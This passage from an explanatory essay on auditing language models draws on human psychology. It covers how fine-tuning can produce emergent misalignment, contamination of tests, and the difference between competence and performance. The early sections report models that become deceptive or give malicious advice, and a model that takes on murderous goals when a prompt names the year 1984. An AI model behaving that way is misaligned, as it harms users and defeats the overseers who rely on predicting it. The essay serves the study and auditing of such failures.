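Awasthi and colleagues found that distance between inputs did not predict spillover, which seems to contradict Li and colleagues. But the distant inputs in that experiment were mostly longer versions of the same kinds of input, like (3, 0) in the example. Cosine distance is 0 between (1, 0) and (3, 0) and 1 between (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it would have predicted the spillover correctly here. This may be why it worked for Gemma when straight-line distance did not. Overlap in the weights would be an even better measure, but it takes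 much more computation for a large model.

### What an auditor could do before training

Before fine-tuning begins, an auditor can run the original model on the training prompts and on several thousand varied test prompts, then rank the test prompts by cosine distance from the training prompts. The nearest prompts are the first place to look for side effects. Because distance is such a weak predictor for individual prompts, the auditor should test many of them, in several wordings. Some test prompts should copy the format of the training data, such as a request for a Python string, even if the subject is completely different.

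The auditor can also read the training data and ask what else would be true of someone who gave these answers. For the bird names, the speaker might live in the 19th century. The developers could then add examples that contradict this hypothesis, such as a modern answer about recent inventions. The experiment with recipes shows that some of these examples need to be close to the training data. Good answers about fishing trips would probably have helped more than thousands of harmless recipes for meat.

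A trial run is the most informative check, preferably with a control. Zhang and colleagues found that even training models on a website's most popular answers to chemistry questions made them somewhat misaligned, though less so than training on the least popular answers. If the auditor trains one copy of the model on the real data and another on harmless answers to the same prompts, the difference between the two copies shows what the content of the answers contributed.

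The control also shows the main weakness of using distance to make predictions. Betley and colleagues' secure and insecure datasets used the same 6,000 prompts, so distances based on those prompts are identical for both, yet only the insecure one made models misaligned. Distance can help predict where harmful behavior will spread, but the auditor needs another way to find out whether training on the data will produce it.

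Zhang and colleagues got closer to predicting individual answers. They used a model's activations on the test prompts before fine-tuning to explain 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmless its answers were after fine-tuning. But they had to fit their predictor to scores from the fine-tuned model. A developer could fit the predictor on a trial run and apply it to the full run, though nobody has shown that it would work on a new dataset.

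The amount of misalignment is also hard to predict. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it depended heavily on seemingly minor features of the training data. Evans says that the bird names change some models but not others, and that researchers don't yet know why.

Auditors also cannot infer the form misalignment will take from a forecast of its amount. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tracked eight kinds of misaligned behaviour across eight models and 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave very differently. An auditor who tests only for malicious advice might miss a model that has mainly become deceptive.

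The hardest cases involve a trigger that the training data never mentions. Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model on the goals of the Terminator from the second film, who protects people. When a prompt said the year was 1984, the year the first film takes place, the model adopted the murderous goals of the Terminator from that film. Nothing in the training set was harmful, and 1984 didn't appear in it as a trigger. To predict this, an auditor would have had to recognize the character and remember the first film.

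## What human experiments assume, and where models break the assumptions

Psychologists can learn a lot from a few answers because they already know a lot about people. They can assume, for example, that a participant hasn't memorized the published results, and that ten participants are ten different people. Neither assumption is safe for a language model. The table shows the assumption most likely to fail in each kind of test.

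| Case | Quantity measured | Assumption most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Number game | Numbers accepted after a few examples | Failure shows that the ability is absent |
| Logical rules | Labels and stated rules | Different methods find the same concept |
| Values inferred from actions | Preferences attributed to a person | The same word carries the same content |
| Typicality | Ranking of a category's members | The participant hasn't read the experiment |
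| Sparse autoencoders | Latents that two words share | Different methods find the same concept |
| Moral concepts | Labels and refusals near a boundary | The same word carries the same content |
| Generalization gradients | Fall in a response with distance | Different methods find the same concept |
| Emergent misalignment | Harmful answers on new subjects | Repeated answers stand for a population |

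### Do different methods find the same concept?

A psychologist can find out how similar people think a turtle and a lizard are by asking for a rating or by working it out from their answers to other questions. The choice of method shouldn't matter much if the same concepts produce all the answers. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians.

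The researchers compared three ways of measuring how similar things are in meaning. In an earlier Belgian study, students listed features of each thing in Dutch, and four raters checked which features applied. In the United States, 18 people chose which of two things was closer in meaning to a third, and 10 people rated the similarity of every pair from 1 to 7. The researchers made a map from each set of answers and calculated how much of the variation in distances on one map was explained by the distances on another. They then repeated all three tasks with GPT-3.

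| Methods compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Features and choices among three | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Features and pair ratings | 0.84 | under 0.5 |
| Choices among three and pair ratings | 0.72 | under 0.5 |

People's maps agreed well despite differences in language, country and task, but GPT-3's did not, mainly because of its pair ratings. Its feature lists explained 89% of the variation in people's pair ratings, while its own pair ratings explained only 51%. GPT-3 may have represented how similar the things were but had trouble expressing it as a number from 1 to 7. An auditor who used only the ratings would have badly underestimated how much GPT-3's concepts resembled people's.

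The human figures are also high partly because of the choice of items. Tools and reptiles are so different that any sensible method will place them far apart, and this division accounts for much of the variation in distance. A set containing only reptiles would be a harder test for both people and models.

Later work has found similar inconsistencies between defining a concept and using it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even after defining a concept correctly, they misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples, and 40% of the examples they wrote themselves were wrong. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote a verse that didn't follow it, and then recognized that the verse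 didn't rhyme.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" argues that human exams work because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku, so a few questions are enough to reveal it. The paper calls a set of questions a *keystone* if no person could answer all of them correctly while misunderstanding the concept. A keystone is a valid test for a model only if the model can't misunderstand the concept in ways that people don't. The argument is sound, but the paper uses examples rather than a human control group to show that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make the models' errors.

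They also asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, to judge it. GPT-4o's two answers conflicted about a third of the time, but those of the reasoning model o3-mini conflicted less than 2% of the time, so this kind of incoherence isn't common to all language models.

Newer models are still more consistent on some tasks than on others. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) reports a similar test of ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when they produced one valid example and then judged it, but only 0.60 when they produced a list of examples.

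Surprisingly, the more consistent models were also more likely to repeat medical mistakes that physicians had identified, though the comparison included only ten models. Within a single model, consistency on a concept didn't predict mistakes about it. Part of the association between models may come from some models' tendency to approve whatever they read. The association became much weaker when the researchers left out a test of whether a model would write an incomplete justification and then endorse it.

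An auditor should measure a concept in at least two ways before saying the model has it. If the methods agree, that would show the result is stable, though the model might still be consistently applying the wrong concept.

### Words that people know through their bodies

Most people who use the word "flower" have smelled one. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested how much of this knowledge models have in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini to rate about 4,400 words on 18 scales that people had already used. Seven of the scales, such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is, weren't tied to a particular sense or movement. Six measured how much people experience the thing through a sense such as smell, and five measured how much they experience it by moving a part of the body.

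For each model and scale, the researchers checked whether the model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. The table shows how often they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

| Kind of scale | Model agreed about as well as another person, or better |
|---|---|
| No particular sense or movement | 16 of 28 comparisons |
| Senses | 4 of 24 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 |

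GPT-4 accounted for all six successes in the last two rows. Unlike GPT-3.5, it was trained on images as well as text, and its biggest improvements over GPT-3.5 were on scales related to vision. How closely a scale was related to vision explained 70% of the variation in improvement across scales. When Gemini, which was also trained on images, was compared with the text-only PaLM, the figure was 26%. Both comparisons support the idea that images help, but the newer models also differed from the older ones in other ways that their developers haven't disclosed.

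The models and the people also answered slightly different questions. When the researchers asked a model how much it experienced something by smelling, it replied that it had no body, so they instead asked how much "human beings" experience it. People were reporting their own experience, while the models were estimating other people's. Even perfect agreement would have shown only that a model could accurately estimate how people experience things.

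The size of the gap also depended on the question. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.66 for experience through the hand and arm, but at 0.88 for a related set of ratings about grasping. People's own answers to these two questions correlated at only 0.55, so the questions measure somewhat different things. Still, the result is a reason not to treat one low score as a general lack of knowledge about hands.

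Training can reduce the gap without giving a model a body. In *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on people's sensory and movement ratings. This raised the correlation between the distances separating English words on the model's map and on people's from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch sensory ratings instead raised it to 0.58. But training on questions and answers improved the model's ratings much less, so the model may have learned mostly how people fill in rating questionnaires.

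A person can also have a concept without the usual experience. People born with little or no sight can know a great deal about how colours relate to one another. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) cites similar evidence for language models, whose vectors for colour words are arranged in a way that matches human colour perception.

A blog post, *Conceptual coherence for concrete categories in humans and LLMs*, suggests that people's concepts of tools and reptiles stay stable across tasks because people have seen and handled these things, whereas a model has only the contexts in which words appear. If so, people should lose much of their advantage with abstract concepts. A researcher could test this by using all three methods on concepts such as honesty, fairness and loyalty, and either result would be useful to an auditor.

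The word "similar" may mean different things to people and models. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) gives examples in which most people matched "cat" with "meow", because the two go together, while models matched it with "rat", because both are animals. The examples are too few to show how common this difference is. But if an auditor asked which of two acts was more similar to lying, a model might choose the one that is the same kind of act, while a person might choose the one that usually occurs in the same circumstances.

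For concepts of harm, the differences are likely to matter most where people rely on physical experience. A model might correctly rank a burn as worse than a bruise because many people have written that it is, but have little evidence for comparing two injuries that people rarely write about. An auditor could ask people who have had both injuries to compare them and check whether the model's answer matches theirs.

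### A participant who has read the experiment

The text used to train a language model may include the experiments that researchers later use to test it, a problem called *contamination*. This is a serious concern for typicality, because some of the standard ratings are from the 1970s and textbooks often repeat the example of the robin and the penguin. A model could give human-like ratings by recalling what people said, without having a concept organized like theirs.

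*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used psychological questionnaires. The models could recall the questions accurately, score the answers, and adjust their own answers to reach a target score. A researcher who gives such a model a personality questionnaire therefore can't easily tell whether the score describes its usual behaviour or a persona it is adopting.

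Famous tasks have the same problem. In a false-belief task, a child has to predict where someone will look for an object that was moved while they were away. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes a study in which GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-olds on such tasks. In a second study, small changes to the stories made models do much worse, though the stories still required the same kind of reasoning. GPT-3 had almost certainly seen false-belief tasks during training, so its original score was weak evidence that it could reason about beliefs.

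The simplest control is to use new items. Mancoridis and colleagues, for example, took some of their poems from competitions held after the models' training data ended. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) recommends a similar approach for word ratings but warns that outsiders can't verify when a model's training data ends. Researchers can also include a unique string of characters in the files of a new test. Developers can filter out files containing the string before training, and researchers can check whether a model has memorized it. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes this method and another, in which a question has several acceptable answers but the published test counts only one as correct. A model that reliably picks that answer has probably seen the test.

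Searching the training data for copies is less reliable, because a search for matching words will miss paraphrases. Few developers publish their training data anyway.

A model may score lower on new items because they are harder, so a lower score doesn't prove contamination. Suppose a model's typicality ratings correlate with people's at 0.8 on the old items and 0.5 on the new ones. If two groups of people agree with each other at 0.9 on the old items and 0.55 on the new ones, the new items are probably harder to rank. If the two groups agree at 0.9 on both, contamination becomes a more likely explanation. Contamination also doesn't explain every odd result. Larger models' word probabilities are often worse at predicting how long people take to read each word, and *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) found that leaked test texts were not the reason.

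Invented categories offer stronger protection because there are no published ratings of them. An auditor could describe 20 imaginary creatures called "dovels", calculate each one's family resemblance from its features, and ask a model which are the best examples of a dovel. The model would have to work from the descriptions. It might still recognize the design and count shared features because it has read that psychologists do so. To make this less likely, the auditor could ask indirectly, such as by asking it to choose one dovel to illustrate a children's dictionary.

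If an auditor only wants to know whether a model can tell a user what most people think, it doesn't matter whether the model is recalling a table of ratings. But an auditor who wants to predict how the model will treat unfamiliar cases needs to know whether its answers came from a concept it can apply to those cases.

### Ten answers are not ten people

Researchers often ask a model the same question ten times and average the answers, much as they would average the answers of ten people. The two averages measure different things. Suppose the researchers want to estimate the average answer of a population. If they choose *n* participants at random and ask each of them *k* times, the expected squared error of their estimate is

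σ_b² / *n* + σ_w² / (*nk*),

where σ_b² is the variance between participants and σ_w² is the variance between one participant's repeated answers. Let the first be 1 and the second 0.25. Ten people who each answer once give an error of 0.1 + 0.025, or 0.125. One person who answers ten times gives an error of 1 + 0.025, or 1.025. Asking that person a million times would still leave an error of about 1, because repetition never reveals how other people differ.

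Asking a model ten times is like asking one person ten times. Mancoridis and Hitzig repeated 200 of their tests five times each, and on average 92% of the runs gave the most common result for that test. Random results would have scored 69%, so the models were fairly stable. The 92% doesn't measure whether another model, or the same model with a differently worded prompt, would have agreed.

Repeated runs can reveal even less if the settings remove most of the randomness. In the study of sensory features, Xu and colleagues ran each model four times at a *temperature* of 0, which makes a model choose the most probable token at each step. They compared the four nearly identical sets of answers with ratings from more than 4,000 people. This was a reasonable way to find the models' usual answers, but it couldn't show whether a model's answers varied as people's do.

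A model can also agree with people better than they agree with one another without resembling a typical person. Suppose three people rate a word 4, 5 and 6. Any two of them differ by 1.33 points on average, but a model that answers 5 differs from them by only 0.67. GPT-4 agreed with people better than they agreed with one another on several scales, including pleasantness. Answers near the middle are useful for estimating an average, but they hide the disagreement between people that matters near the boundary of a moral concept.

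Using more models helps only if there are enough of them and they differ enough. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) reports that larger models' ratings of 766 words were closer to people's. The analysis had 100 data points, but these came from pairing just five models with 20 people, and the models differed in more than size. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, tested 77 open models on choices among three things. They found that training models to follow instructions strongly affected agreement with people, while the number of parameters had little effect.

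Even 77 models aren't equivalent to 77 people chosen at random, because many come from the same few companies or learned from much of the same text. Nearly all the models in the one-word census answered "oak" when asked for a tree, and such agreement may reflect this shared background.

The best sample depends on the auditor's question. To describe how language models in general treat a concept, the auditor needs many different models. To decide whether to release one particular model, the auditor needs many different requests and wordings, because every user will talk to the same model. A human adviser's odd idea of harm affects only that adviser's clients, but the same idea in a widely used model could affect millions of people.

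### When failure doesn't mean inability

Psychologists distinguish *performance* from *competence* because a student who knows a subject well can fail an exam from nerves, and one who doesn't know it at all can pass by cheating. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They argue that researchers readily use the distinction to explain away a model's successes but rarely apply it to a model's failures.

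They describe two errors that come from treating people as the standard. The first, *auxiliary oversight*, is assuming that a model that fails a test lacks the ability being tested, when something else might have caused the failure. The test might require an unrelated skill. For example, a model may do badly when asked which of two sentences is more grammatical, yet correctly give "every child has studied" a higher probability than "every child have studied". The model may need more computation, such as a chance to reason step by step. Or one process may interfere with another, as when a network has learned a general method for addition but still relies partly on memorized answers.

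Unequal test conditions can make models look less capable than people. In one study, people did better than language models on sentences with several clauses nested inside one another, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. When another researcher gave models a few examples first, the models did as well as people or better.

*Mechanistic chauvinism* is the assumption that a model lacks an ability if it uses a different method from people. A model that adds numbers correctly by a general method can add, even if no person uses that method. A model that had only memorized a large table of sums couldn't add, because it would fail on any sum outside the table. Dismissing a latent for birds just because it is equally active for robins and penguins, when people consider robins more typical, would be the same mistake.

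The opposite error is *anthropomorphism*, attributing human traits to a model without enough evidence. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's judgments about what people believe and want matched human judgments in one setting but were inconsistent across settings. A researcher who had seen only the first result might have concluded that GPT-4o understood other minds as people do. The jump in models' activations between 9 and 10 could mislead researchers in the same way, because it looks like a human category boundary but reflects the number of digits.

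If auditors could blame every failure on the test, no result would count against a model. Millière and Buckner point out that explanations based on performance limits need independent evidence, even for people. A good way to check such an explanation is to predict which change to the test will help. If a model fails because it can't use a scale from 1 to 7, it should do better when it chooses between two options instead. The auditor also has to make sure that the change doesn't give away the answer, as the list of properties that helped GPT-4o in the number game might have done.

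Both performance and competence matter for safety. If a model needs a hint to recognize that deleting an allergy warning is dangerous, it is unsafe for users who don't provide one, though its developers may find the problem easy to fix. If a model fails to show a dangerous ability, such as writing malicious code, someone may still find a prompt that works. An auditor should therefore test a safeguard under ordinary conditions and a dangerous ability under the conditions most likely to reveal it.

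### Why compare models with people at all?

Millière and Rathkopf consider the objection that human thinking is the only suitable standard, because people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learn from what people write. They reply that human abilities are a good place to start, but that a model doesn't have to match them to count as having an ability of its own. Their reply is convincing if the question is what models can do.

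A better defence of human benchmarks is that people have to live with these systems and oversee them, which is true even if people aren't the best or only example of intelligence. People write instructions in ordinary words, check a small number of cases, and assume that the system will handle the rest sensibly. This usually works when people instruct each other because they share most of their concepts. Suresh and colleagues make a similar point about communication, noting that readers can still understand Homer because many of his concepts fit with ours.

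The argument about keystones shows why this matters. If a model can misunderstand a policy only in ways that a person might, a few well-chosen questions will reveal the misunderstanding. If it can go wrong in other ways, its overseers would have to check far more cases without knowing where to look. Emergent misalignment surprised even the AI safety researchers surveyed about it, which suggests that models can go wrong in ways people don't anticipate. A model with strange but excellent concepts might do well on every test and still be harder to supervise than a less capable one whose mistakes people could anticipate.

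This defence supports comparing models with people on the concepts that overseers rely on. It doesn't require a model to use human methods internally, or to copy judgments that its developers consider mistaken. It also suggests a more direct test than measuring similarity. An auditor could show people ten of a model's decisions about harmful requests, ask them to predict its next twenty, and compare their accuracy with how well they predict another person's decisions. A difference in which harms the model rates as most typical would be a minor concern for oversight if people predicted both equally well, but human-like ratings would offer little reassurance if people predicted the model's decisions much less accurately.
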